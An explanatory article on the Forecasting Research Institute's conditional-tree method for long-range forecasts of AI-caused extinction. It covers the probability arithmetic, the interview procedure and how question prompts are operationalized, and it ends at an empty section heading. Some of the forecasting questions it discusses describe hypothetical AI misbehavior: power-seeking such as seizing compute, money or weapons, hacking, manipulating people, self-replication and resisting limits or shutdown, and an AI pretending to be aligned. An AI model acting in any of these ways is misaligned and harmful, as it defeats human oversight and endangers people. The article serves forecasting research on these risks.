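# Conditional trees: finding the near-term questions that would most change a long-run forecast

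## What a conditional tree is and what problem it addresses

A conditional tree is a forecasting tool for questions whose answers lie decades away. To build one, researchers ask people which earlier events would most change their forecast on such a question. They then link those events to the distant outcome with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how forecasts can inform decisions, developed the method and tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The method is not specific to AI, and FRI explains it with examples from vaccination and climate change.

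### Why a forecast for 2100 needs nearer questions

The usual way to judge forecasters is to score their predictions once the outcomes are known. If someone gives a 70% chance that the euro will fall below a certain price within a year, the forecast can be scored when the year ends. Scores over many questions show whose judgment deserves trust. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used tournaments of this kind to identify "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on short-term questions.

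This procedure doesn't work for a question about 2100, because nobody deciding on AI policy this decade can wait until then for a score. When the forecasting website Metaculus put FRI's extinction question to the public, in a series called *Conditional Trees* (2024), it listed an end date of July 1, 2100. Even forecasts over much shorter periods can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that people had made in 1988 and 1997, and the full set could not be resolved until 2022.

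There is little good evidence so far that accuracy on short-term questions shows whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) report in *A Better Crystal Ball* that even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to tell from random guessers three to five years out. FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions (of 172) that had resolved was correlated with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Later rounds could still turn up a link, because 38 questions is a small sample and many of them concerned rare events or slow-moving trends.

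The remaining option is to watch for nearer events that bear on the distant one. Forecasting platforms have many near-term questions about AI, but questions tend to become popular because people are interested in the answers. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the platforms aren't looking for questions that would shift a forecast of something else, and FRI went on to measure how far the popular ones fall short of doing so. In an example from Scoblic and Tetlock, forecasters can estimate the probability that Vladimir Putin will give up power within two years, but that estimate doesn't show what his departure would mean for relations between Russia and the United States, which is what a policymaker wants to know.

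*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often of doubtful relevance, while clearly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. Conditional trees try to ease this trade-off by asking forecasters to quantify each question's relevance as well as forecast its answer.

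### The quantities in a tree

The distant question at the end of a tree is the *ultimate question*, or U. In FRI's study, U is whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. An *indicator question*, or c, resolves earlier, and its answer would change the forecast of U. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a climate example in which U is whether climate change will cause more than 2 billion people to die or lose their homes by 2100, and c is what the average global temperature will be in 2040. The 2040 temperature would help forecast U but would not settle it.

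Three probabilities describe the link between the two questions:

- P(U) is a person's forecast of the ultimate question today.
- P(c) is the chance they give to the indicator event.
- P(U|c) is their forecast of U on the assumption that the indicator event has happened.

Dividing P(U|c) by P(U) gives the *relative risk*, which is how many times as likely U becomes if c happens. A relative risk of 1 means that c makes no difference, and a value below 1 means that c makes U less likely.

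Suppose a forecaster puts U at 2% and c at 25%, and would raise the forecast of U to 5% if c happened. The relative risk is 2.5. These three numbers also fix what the forecaster should believe if c does *not* happen, because today's forecast has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

0.02 = 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.01

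So if c does not occur, the forecast should drop to 1%. People often overlook this half of the calculation. Anyone who says that an event would alarm them should be somewhat reassured if it doesn't happen.

The same equation limits how much an event can raise the probability of U. P(U|c) cannot exceed P(U) divided by P(c), which is 8% here, so an event with a 25% chance can make U at most four times as likely. FRI's survey checked answers against this limit and prompted respondents to revise any that exceeded it.

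A *crux* is an indicator question whose answer would substantially change a given person's forecast of U. One forecaster's crux may be irrelevant to another. In FRI's main survey, every question had at least one respondent who would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

A question with a large relative risk may still not be worth asking, because the event may be too unlikely. Karger and colleagues compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea. The attack would dramatically raise anyone's forecast of nuclear extinction, but they give it a chance of less than 1 in 100,000, so the question will almost certainly resolve "no" and teach forecasters nothing. The skirmishes are far more likely but would barely change the forecast. Useful questions fall between these extremes, so FRI's measure of a question's worth, its *value of information* (VOI),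 weights the size of each change in the forecast by its probability.

Events in 2030 still can't prove a forecast for 2100 right, and that includes P(U|c). In 2030, researchers can check whether c happened, how well people forecast it, and whether those people then changed their forecasts of U by as much as they had said they would. FRI proposes to make this last check once its questions begin to resolve.

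### How to read a tree

FRI introduces the layout with an invented example in which the ultimate question is whether a certain person will catch a disease. The first indicator is vaccination. Someone known to be vaccinated is half as likely to be infected as someone whose vaccination status is unknown. The second is exposure to the disease. If the vaccinated person turns out to have been exposed, infection becomes 3.5 times as likely.

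If the initial forecast is 10% (FRI's example gives only the multipliers), learning of the vaccination halves it to 5%. Learning of the exposure then multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%. The result is the same if the exposure is learned first, and it is higher than the initial 10% despite the vaccination.

When FRI says "half as likely", it is comparing the forecast after learning the answer with the forecast before, which already allowed for the possibility of vaccination. Doctors usually state a relative risk by comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people. If half the population has had the vaccine and the average risk is 10%, then a 5% risk for the vaccinated implies 15% for everyone else. The vaccinated are half as likely as the average person to fall ill, but a third as likely as the unvaccinated. The multipliers in a tree therefore show a smaller effect than a direct comparison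 of "yes" with "no" would.

Besides the multipliers, a full diagram shows the date and the current P(U) at the top. The first indicator question is below them, with the probability of each answer, and each answer leads to the next indicator question. The probabilities in the second layer can depend on the answer in the first. Each path down the tree ends in its own forecast of U.

Karger and colleagues drew two trees, again with made-up numbers, to contrast a good first question with a bad one. The first question in the good tree is whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. If so, the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45%; if not, it is 10%. At the ends of the branches, forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 range from 1% to 20%. The first question in the bad tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win baseball's World Series.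 The chance of rapid growth is 15% whether or not they win, and the forecasts of catastrophe further down are the same on both sides.

### How a tree differs from a full Bayesian network

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. In a Bayesian network, arrows connect uncertain events, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Each additional yes-or-no influence doubles the size of the table, so an event with four needs 16 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024.

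People who have never seen such a network need a good deal of support to build one. *BARD* (2020) describes a system for this, with a multi-user web platform, short online courses, a structured procedure for group discussion and a tool that generates explanations of the finished model. FRI's interviewees, by contrast, picked up the basics of conditional trees in about ten minutes, which matters when a senior researcher has agreed to talk for an hour. But a tree with a handful of events leaves out most of what the expert believes about the subject.

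The links in a tree also need not be causal. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm but doesn't cause it, and it would make a good indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) neither restricted its interviewees to causes nor asked them which of their links were causal. This makes the interviews easier and the results harder to act on. Will Aldred, a reader who commented on FRI's summary of the study, was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", an incident in which AI does visible harm short of catastrophe. Such an incident would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought. It might also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously, which would lower the risk. P(U|c) combines both effects, so a policymaker can't conclude from a high value that preventing c would make anyone safer.

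### Where the method came from

FRI names two older methods as related to its own, Bayesian networks and the Delphi survey. In a Delphi survey, a technique from the RAND Corporation, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Delphi is a disciplined way to collect expert opinion, but it does not by itself provide a way to choose which questions to ask.

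The more direct ancestor is the "question cluster" that Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in 2020. They wanted to combine scenario planning, which describes several distant futures without indicating which is likely, with probabilistic forecasting, which gives odds but only on narrow, near-term events. The two are rarely used together. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". The questions in a cluster for the triumphant scenario might be whether China will control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer would decide between the scenarios, but if the forecasts all moved in the same direction, Washington would have reason to reconsider its strategy long before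 2050. Other methods also descend from the proposal, including the procedure in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), which breaks a strategic issue into "drivers" and then into measurable signals.

The simplest clusters rest on informed hunches about which events go together. In March 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a more demanding approach, in which teams arrange their questions into conditional trees. To build a tree, a team must put the events in order and say how much each one changes the chances of the next. Karger and colleagues also suggested comparing trees by a score called the "Evidence Ratio", which is high when forecasts differ a lot between the two branches of a question and forecasters agree within each branch. FRI's study used VOI instead.

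The XPT, held the same year, gave FRI a practical reason to want a better method. Its organisers had asked domain experts for fairly unstructured comments on the draft questions. McCaslin and colleagues think that this improved the questions but did not reveal which were the most informative. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuading others. It therefore makes sense to ask forecasters which events would change their minds.

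### FRI's study

FRI ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023, added a survey on combinations of questions in early 2024, and released its report in August 2024. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They used the interviews to write 75 forecasting questions, and two groups then rated a selection. The eight *skeptical superforecasters* put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average. The eleven *concerned experts* put it at 16.8%, about 67 times as high. FRI recruited the experts largely through its funder and the effective altruism community, so their average is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. And because all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the concerned raters were experts, readers can't tell from the study whether a difference between the groups comes from their outlook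 or their training.

Both groups were forecasting "extinction", defined as the world's population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. AI would count as a proximate cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave several million people alive, so the question would still resolve "no" unless the population later fell below 5,000.

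## Interviewing people about the events that would change their minds

Karger and colleagues envisioned forecasting teams that would practice on games such as Battleship, where researchers can measure how efficiently a player asks questions, before building their trees. FRI instead interviewed people one at a time, for about an hour each. Its own staff worked out the precise wording of questions, so interviewees had to know the subject but not how to write a forecasting question. McCaslin and colleagues published a script with notes on what went badly, so another group can repeat the procedure or improve it.

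### Fixing the outcome and choosing the interviewees

The first step is to settle the ultimate question. The interviewer should have an exact definition ready in case the interviewee asks, but McCaslin and colleagues think a common-sense understanding is enough, because the interview is meant to find indicators. This saves time, but someone who hears "extinction" and pictures the collapse of civilization may name events that hardly affect the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

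The next step is to choose the interviewees. FRI wanted people from four groups, based on whether they put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above or below 10%, and whether they thought artificial general intelligence, or AI that transforms society on a similar scale, was more or less than 30 years away. To find experts, FRI used snowball sampling, in which early contacts suggest later ones. It began with recommendations from its funder and its own networks.

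Most of the experts ended up in one of the four groups. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median expert in the XPT had said 3%. FRI didn't ask directly when they expected advanced AI, but those who saw more risk generally seemed to expect it sooner. Of all 21 experts, 13 worked directly on AI risk, for example in technical safety or governance, and most of the others came from related fields such as machine learning and had published views on the subject.

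FRI added three superforecasters to bring in more people with low forecasts. All three had been especially active in the XPT and put the risk below 10%. Three people are too few to show what skeptics in general would watch for, and because FRI picked them for their views on risk, they may not have filled the gap in views on timing.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that they didn't need a representative sample, because they wanted to know whether interviews lead to better questions. That seems right for that purpose, since a question's quality doesn't depend on who thought of it, and other people rate the questions later. But the sample can't show how common any worry is among AI researchers, and it limits which events get into the pool. If an economist who expects slow progress would watch for a signal that nobody in FRI's network has considered, scoring the questions afterward won't add it.

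One of FRI's closing questions could help with this. Interviewers sometimes asked interviewees to name people they respected but disagreed with, and those people could be interviewed next. The researcher who wrote the notes couldn't remember whether FRI had found anyone this way. FRI also has a wider pool to draw on now, since its *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

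### The hour, step by step

The interview follows this order:

1. The interviewer spends about five minutes on what a conditional tree is, using a diagram, then promises confidentiality and asks permission to record. Any worked example should come from an unrelated subject, so that it doesn't plant ideas.
2. The interviewee gives P(U), their current forecast of the ultimate question, and names the main forces that could raise or lower it over the next few decades. This takes five to ten minutes.
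3. The interviewee brainstorms events that could happen by the first date, that are at least 10% likely, and that would raise the forecast the most.
4. The interviewer reads the list back, and the interviewee picks the best event. Combining several with "and" or "or" is fine as long as the result is a yes-or-no question.
5. The interviewee estimates P(c), the chance of the event, and then P(U|c), the forecast of U if it happens. If time remains, they add detail or concrete examples.
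6. The interviewer adds the event and the new forecast to a diagram on a shared screen, then repeats steps 3 to 5 for the next date. The first date takes 15 to 20 minutes and each later one 10 to 15.
7. A few closing questions cover who has influenced the interviewee and whom they respectfully disagree with.

These steps can take up to 70 minutes in total, and FRI's interviewers often ran out of time. They soon stopped asking interviewees to rank other people's events. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that dropping the third date would save another 10 to 15 minutes.

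Step 2 is harder than it looks. Some interviewees had already worked on a forecast, for the XPT or elsewhere, and could answer fairly quickly. Most had thought a lot about AI-caused extinction but had spent less time working out a precise probability for 2100, and many hesitated. According to the notes, interviewers should ask for a rough, provisional figure but insist on a single number, and should turn down conditional answers, such as a high probability "if we do nothing from this point on". Suppose an expert says 40%, assuming no further work on safety. If they then choose "no progress on safety research by 2030" as an event, their forecast will barely move, because they already assumed this in the starting figure.

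For the rest of the hour the interviewer should say little. According to the notes, interviewers should ask open questions ("How would you describe it?") rather than leading ones, and avoid filling silences. If the interviewee gets stuck, the interviewer can return to the forces named in step 2. Interviewers should complete their notes within an hour after the conversation, because someone will have to turn a loosely described event into a precise question. The format didn't work well with some interviewees, mostly older professors, and FRI couldn't always turn what they said into questions.

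FRI didn't ask for P(c) in its actual interviews, which McCaslin and colleagues regret, and it added the question to step 5 only in hindsight. Suppose an expert puts U at 20% and says that a certain event would raise the forecast to 38%. If P(c) is 10%, the forecast drops only to 18% when the event fails to happen, so the expert will most likely learn almost nothing. If P(c) is 50%, the forecast drops to 2%, so the expert will learn a lot whether or not the event happens. An interviewer who doesn't know P(c) can't tell these cases apart.

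### How likely the events should be

The 10% threshold excludes events so improbable that the answer is practically known in advance. Even so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over likelier, less dramatic ones, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this. That is plausible, because in step 3 interviewers ask for the event that would raise the forecast the *most*, and require only that it be at least 10% likely. The natural response is the most alarming event that can still pass as 10% likely. It might work better to ask which question the interviewee would most like answered today.

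There are two arguments for a higher threshold. First, people may anchor on 10% and look for events near that probability, although likelier events may be more useful to consider. Second, experts sometimes give dangerous events in their field a higher probability than superforecasters do, so an event that an expert considers 10% likely could seem only 2% likely to the forecasters who later rate the question. McCaslin and colleagues aren't sure the second argument should count, since for many uses of a tree there's no reason to aim for events that superforecasters find likely.

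The 10% threshold is weaker at the later dates, because the probability could be conditional on an earlier event in the same tree. If three events each have a 10% chance given the previous one, the chance of all three happening is only 1 in 1,000. This causes no problem while the events are kept together, but a rater who sees the third event alone may think it very unlikely.

The prize may have further encouraged interviewees to suggest dramatic events. FRI promised them $1,000 if a question from their interview was one of the "highest value" in the project, but for lack of time it didn't explain what that meant. Only the top questions could win, so there was no penalty for a bold suggestion that failed. The prize also depended on how other people would rate the question, so an expert who wanted the money had reason to guess at the raters' views, even though the interviewer was asking what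 would change the expert's *own* mind. FRI offered the prize to every interviewee, so the study can't show whether it improved the questions.

### Which dates, and good news or bad

FRI began with three fixed dates, 2030, 2050 and 2070, to match questions in the XPT. These suited people who expected slow progress. But someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 thinks the outcome will probably be settled well before 2050, and has little to say about warning signs after that. Some early interviews were less useful as a result, so FRI let interviewees propose their own dates. For other subjects, McCaslin and colleagues recommend finding out what timescale most people in the field have in mind and using the same dates for everyone. If there is no consensus, it may be better to set the dates person by person, although the resulting questions are harder to compare.

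All the interviews worked forward in time. An interviewer could also start from the last date and work back, asking first what the world would look like shortly before a catastrophe and then what would come before that. McCaslin and colleagues expect this to produce rather different events but don't know whether those would be better.

By default, interviewers asked for signs of rising risk. If the interviewee started with a very high forecast, or reached one after the first event or two, the interviewer could ask for good news instead, because a person who puts U at 60% can't raise that forecast by more than a factor of 1.67 but can lower it by much more. McCaslin and colleagues admit that they had no very principled reason for asking about rising risk by default. In theory the direction shouldn't matter, because it is good news when an alarming event doesn't happen, but people asked for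 good news probably think of different events.

Three of the trees show the range. One interviewee kept to the default dates and to bad news:

- By 2030, AI shuts many people out of some important administrative domain, for example through a blacklist, and the response is inadequate.
- By 2050, AI systems that control much of the physical world cause deaths, and the policy response is again inadequate.
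- By 2070, there is still no advanced AI that reliably does what people intend.

Another interviewee chose 2027, 2032 and 2037 and gave only good news: first a major technical advance in making AI safe, then current methods no longer producing more capable systems, and finally a new generation of researchers who take the safety problem seriously. A third gave a mix of good and bad news, starting with the arrival of AI that can plan strategically, followed by unusually good progress in understanding how AI systems work, and then a disaster that brings the United States, China and other countries together.

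Each of these is a single path. The first interviewee's answers don't show what they would watch for in 2050 if the 2030 event *doesn't* happen, and a complete tree needs forecasts for that branch too.

### What the interviews produced

All 24 interviewees gave events for at least two dates, and 18 gave events for a third. Some gave several events for one date, so there were 73 question prompts in total. FRI split two of these into separate questions, which seems to be how it got 75 questions.

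For the first date, 24 prompts were about 2030 or 2032 and five were about 2026 or 2027. For the second, 13 of the 26 prompts were about 2050, and for the third, ten of the 18 were about 2070. Ten interviewees used all three default dates. The later prompts sometimes had little substance. One person's event for 2070 was that attitudes would remain as "blase" as in 2050, and FRI didn't write a question for it.

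On average, interviewees said that an event would multiply their forecast of U by 1.89, which would take someone from 15% to about 28%. The middle half of the answers lay between 1.3 and 2, so a few large ones probably pulled the average up. These changes are fairly modest, given that people had picked the events they thought would matter most. Part of the reason is that a forecast can't exceed 100%, so a person who starts at 50% can at most double it.

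The average leaves out three answers from one interviewee whose probabilities were logically incoherent. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because FRI couldn't check the interview answers against the limit it later applied in its survey without knowing P(c).

It isn't clear how well these figures predict how much people will change their forecasts when an event happens. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments that compared people who supposed that an event had happened with people who learned that it had. Those who only supposed it changed their other probabilities less. If the same is true of forecasts about 2100, real events will change minds more than the interviews suggest. But FRI had asked for large changes and offered money for valuable questions, which gave interviewees some reason to exaggerate.

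Many of the experts said the exercise made them think in new ways and come up with ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. Several mentioned the format, and McCaslin and colleagues report that moving through successive dates was new to many. This is encouraging, but the experts were speaking to the people who had designed the interview. FRI also had no comparison group of experts who spent an hour just listing good forecasting questions. Some of the benefit may have come from an hour of uninterrupted thought with an attentive listener rather than from drawing a tree.

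## Turning interview answers into questions that can be resolved

After each interview, FRI had notes on a few events, most of which couldn't yet serve as forecasting questions. For example, two people betting on "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of how AI systems work inside) could disagree about who won unless someone had decided beforehand what counts as major and who will judge. McCaslin and colleagues call the event as the interviewee described it a *question prompt*. *Operationalization* is turning that prompt into a question people can settle without dispute.

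### The writing team and its template

FRI gave this work to an internal team of eight so that experts didn't have to spend interview time on resolution criteria. A writer drafted several versions of each question from the interview notes. The rest of the team commented, and the interviewer, who had heard the expert explain the idea, had the final say. The team could also send the result to the expert for comment, though McCaslin and colleagues don't report how many experts asked for changes.

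The writers wanted to keep as much of the interviewee's meaning as they could while making the question resolvable. They also wanted the answer to be worth knowing, so they moved thresholds or dropped conditions when an event looked almost certain to happen or not to happen. These aims can conflict, because a change that makes an event more likely may also turn it into a different event from the one the interviewee meant.

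A template required the writers to think of several distinct ways to pose each question and to compare them on these criteria:

- **Relevance:** how much of what mattered in the prompt survives.
- **Efficiency:** how economically the wording captures it.
- **False positives:** cases in which the question would resolve "yes" although the event the expert had in mind hasn't happened.
- **False negatives:** cases in which that event has happened but the question would resolve "no".
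- **Feasibility:** whether anyone will be able to find out the answer, and how clear-cut it will be.
- **Mental load:** how much a forecaster has to read and keep in mind.

Improving a question on one criterion almost always makes it worse on another. Adding a clause to rule out a false positive or an alternative to catch a false negative makes the question longer, and the clause also makes the event less likely, while the alternative makes it more likely.

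The team did not turn 15 of the 73 prompts into finished questions. It left out three because they were too similar to others, and at least some of the rest because it ran out of time. Others would have been hard to write even with more time, such as the prompt that by 2050 the economy would be "getting crazy" while still resembling today's.

### Moving a threshold: AI purchasing

One expert's event for 2030 was that AI would be buying goods or services on its own, such as flights or a company's stock, worth more than $1 million a year. The trouble is the figure. A program that booked a thousand flights at $1,000 each would reach it, so the answer was close to certain in advance. In the finished question, "AI autonomous purchasing", any one of three developments is enough:

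- A senior executive of a goods-producing, retail or wholesale company with revenue of at least $500 million states that AI autonomously performs at least 40% of its purchasing.
- A representative survey of chief executives finds that companies in the S&P 500 complete 10% of their purchasing, on average, through AI without direct human involvement.
- AI products designed to make complex, novel purchasing decisions on their own earn at least $10 billion or have at least one million users.

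The new thresholds did make the answer uncertain. On average, the skeptical superforecasters gave the event a 35% chance and the concerned experts 54%. But one executive's statement, which could be a boast, counts for as much as a survey of the largest American companies, which perhaps nobody will run. The two figures in the last alternative are also badly matched. Revenue of $10 billion from a million users would be $10,000 per user, so a consumer product would probably reach the user threshold long before the revenue threshold. A free shopping assistant with a million users might settle the question even if it handled little money.

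Moving a threshold can't make a question relevant, though, and the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction hardly moved on this one.

The study's table of rated questions could mislead readers because it still describes this question using the expert's original threshold of $1 million, which is much lower than the threshold the raters saw.

### Offering alternatives: administrative disempowerment and power-seeking

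The question "Administrative disempowerment warning shot" came from an interviewee who imagined AI shutting people out of some important administrative domain by 2030, with significant harm and an inadequate response. The writers replaced "some important domain" with five alternatives and added real cases to give forecasters a sense of scale.

| What AI systems do | Threshold in one country | Case given for scale |
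|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of the population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 |
| Prevent voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a national election in a liberal democracy | US laws on felons bar about 2.5% of the voting-age population |
| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016 |
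| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of the US population is on a sex offender registry |

Some of these thresholds are easier to meet than others. The UK froze a little over one account for every hundred people, so the asset threshold is close to something that has already happened, except for its requirements about AI and a full year. In the United States, the travel threshold would mean roughly ten million people, more than a hundred times the number on the No Fly List. A forecaster estimating the chance of a "yes" should therefore spend most of the time on the easier alternatives, which may not be the most alarming ones.

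The internet alternative looks especially open to false positives, because it includes restrictions on only part of the internet. Suppose a country required social networks to keep children out, and the networks used AI to estimate users' ages. If this shut out more than a tenth of the population for three months, someone could argue that the question should resolve "yes", though few people would call that a warning shot. It is also unclear when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction, since officials might themselves decide to stop a minority from voting and use software only to find the names.

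The finished question also omits the expert's last two conditions, significant harm and an inadequate response. McCaslin and colleagues say they sometimes removed conditions to make questions more probable, which usually made them simpler too. Here, it also means that nobody has to judge whether a response was adequate. But the question can now resolve "yes" after an episode that the expert might well find reassuring. For example, a bank's AI might wrongly freeze the accounts of 1% of a country's people, and after thirteen months the government might restore the money, pay compensation and tighten the law.

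"Power-seeking behavior warning shot" began as a much shorter prompt, about conflicts with an AI system "that cause you to shut down AI system". In the finished version, developers must try, by 2050, to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has autonomously done at least one of seven things:

- acquired a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
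- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrated the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- spread copies of itself or resisted attempts to limit its activities
- engaged in hacking

The cost condition excludes toy systems and makes the event a little less likely. It isn't demanding, since the writers cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017. Requiring only an *attempt* to shut the system down makes the event more likely. It also keeps the question from wrongly resolving "no" in the worst case, where the developers try and fail.

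The expert was thinking of conflicts that *cause* a shutdown, but the word "after" in the finished text requires only that the shutdown come later. If a company retired an old model on schedule, a year after the model had hacked something, that might count. FRI later posted the question on Metaculus and Manifold under a headline that restores the cause, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* The Metaculus forecast was 70% in October 2024, with 12 forecasters, and the Manifold forecast was 66% in May 2025. In FRI's own survey, the superforecasters had averaged 38% and the experts 54%. Someone who reads only the headline is forecasting a slightly different event, but the gap may have nothing to do with the wording, because different people answered at different times.

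A list of alternatives this varied can also hide a strong signal behind a weak one. Take a forecaster who puts extinction at 2%. They see a 2% chance that developers will shut down an AI that has seized weapons, which would raise the forecast to 10%. They see a 40% chance that the worst offense will be an unauthorized bank account, which would leave the forecast at 2%. If those are the only ways to get a "yes", the forecast given a "yes" is

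(0.02 × 10% + 0.40 × 2%) / 0.42 ≈ 2.4%

so the question looks nearly worthless, although one of its alternatives would multiply the forecast by five. When the event happens, the forecaster will know which alternative it was. Their actual change of mind will then be larger or smaller than the one they gave in the survey, which will complicate FRI's plan to compare the two.

### Asking about an absence: "No aligned AGI"

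The same interviewee's event for 2070 was simply that there would still be no *aligned* AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people intend. The finished question resolves "yes" if no AI system meets all of these conditions by then:

- It answers at least 90% of questions correctly on average, and at least 75% in every subject, in a 57-subject test developed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
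- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first try.
- It performs well on all the leading alignment tests, according to a panel of experts.
- In a survey of leading AI safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned rather than pretending to be, and fewer than 10% of respondents put their confidence below 50%.

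The question resolves "yes" if no system meets all the conditions, so each added condition makes a "yes" more likely. The last condition is strict because a system fails it if a tenth of the researchers doubt that it is aligned, even if it is perfectly safe. The ability tests are looser. A trusted program that did well on exam questions and short coding problems would be enough for a "no", even if no one would call it AGI.

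The more serious flaw is that the question also resolves "yes" if there is no AGI at all. This was the only question in the survey that lowered the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk, but it raised the experts'. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have no AGI than only unaligned AGI.

For example, two hypothetical forecasters might agree that the risk of extinction is zero without AGI, 20% if there is only unaligned AGI, and 2% if there is aligned AGI. They also agree that aligned AGI has a 60% chance of existing by 2070, so both put the chance of a "yes" at 40%. They differ only in how they divide that 40% between no AGI and only unaligned AGI.

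| | No AGI | Only unaligned AGI | P(U) today | P(U) if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 38% | 2% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 30% | 7.2% | 15% |

The same answer lowers A's forecast by more than a third and doubles B's. The two disagree about whether AGI is coming, but someone who saw only these changes might conclude that they disagree about whether alignment matters. It would have been better to ask first whether any system passes the ability tests by 2070 and then, if one does, whether any such system also passes the alignment tests.

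### Joining conditions with "and"

Writers can also put too many conditions in one question. "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response" requires that by 2050 AI systems cause more than a million deaths within a year, that no human in charge intended them, and that within two years a panel finds the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. As with a chain of events in a tree, all three conditions together are much less likely than any one of them, and the superforecasters put the combination at 6%. A "no" would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong or that 900,000 people died.

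McCaslin and colleagues still defend combining conditions, because several weak signals can together make a strong one. They think most of the very best questions probably do this. This question gives their view some support, since it had the superforecasters' highest average score, though mostly because of one person.

Asking about each condition separately would never yield less information than asking one question that joins them, because anyone who knows all the separate answers also knows the combined one. But it would take forecasters more time, because they would have to say what every combination of answers implies for extinction. A joined question is a reasonable shortcut when the expert has a good reason to care about one particular combination.

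### Panels and unclear criteria

The panel in that question would have to estimate how likely another such disaster is, and how likely it would have been if governments had done nothing. Experts could argue about both for years. Using a panel guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict who will sit on the panel and how its members will vote.

Using a panel to resolve a question can also change what the question is about. One expert's event for 2030 was that it is physically possible to create an extinction-level virus and that small groups have the technology. The resulting question, "Extinction-level pathogens feasible", depends instead on a forecast to 2100 by a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists. At least 60% must agree that creating such a pathogen is possible or will probably become so within 70 years, and at least 30% must agree that someone could probably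 produce one for less than $5 million within the same period. The question can therefore resolve "yes" even if 70% of the panel reject the part about cost. Another question resolves "yes" if the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose definition of advanced AI the interviewee had used, says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists.

The writers didn't have many better options. No official statistic measures alignment, and a number that is easy to count may not measure what matters. One question measures whether politicians are neglecting AI safety by comparing how often members of the US Congress mention it with how often they mentioned the Covid pandemic in 2021. Anyone can check that count, but politicians could take AI safety very seriously and still mention it far less than they mentioned Covid.

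Even a criterion that involves no panel can leave it unclear how a question should resolve. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarized a related project in which 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would explain their disagreement. One of the best questions was about tests of AI autonomy by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. One of the criteria for that question requires AI systems to be able to avoid being shut down "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

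A reader of the post found this criterion ambiguous. It could mean that an AI can rent computers from several cloud companies and keep copies of itself on them, so that if one copy is shut down the others replace it, or that an AI can break into secured private computing clusters and run itself across them. The reader thought that for the most advanced models, which need specialized hardware, the second feat would be much harder than anything else on the list and would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do by 2030 could give very different probabilities because they read the criterion differently. Writers could catch some of these problems before a survey goes out by asking a few outsiders to describe an event that would only just count as a "yes".

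## Scoring how much each question would change a forecast

FRI needed to know which of its 75 questions would be most useful for forecasting extinction. It asked people for probabilities and calculated each question's usefulness from their answers, rather than asking them to rate it directly. A question scores zero for anyone whose forecast wouldn't change once they learned the answer, even if they find the question fascinating.

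### Three judgments and a fourth that follows from them

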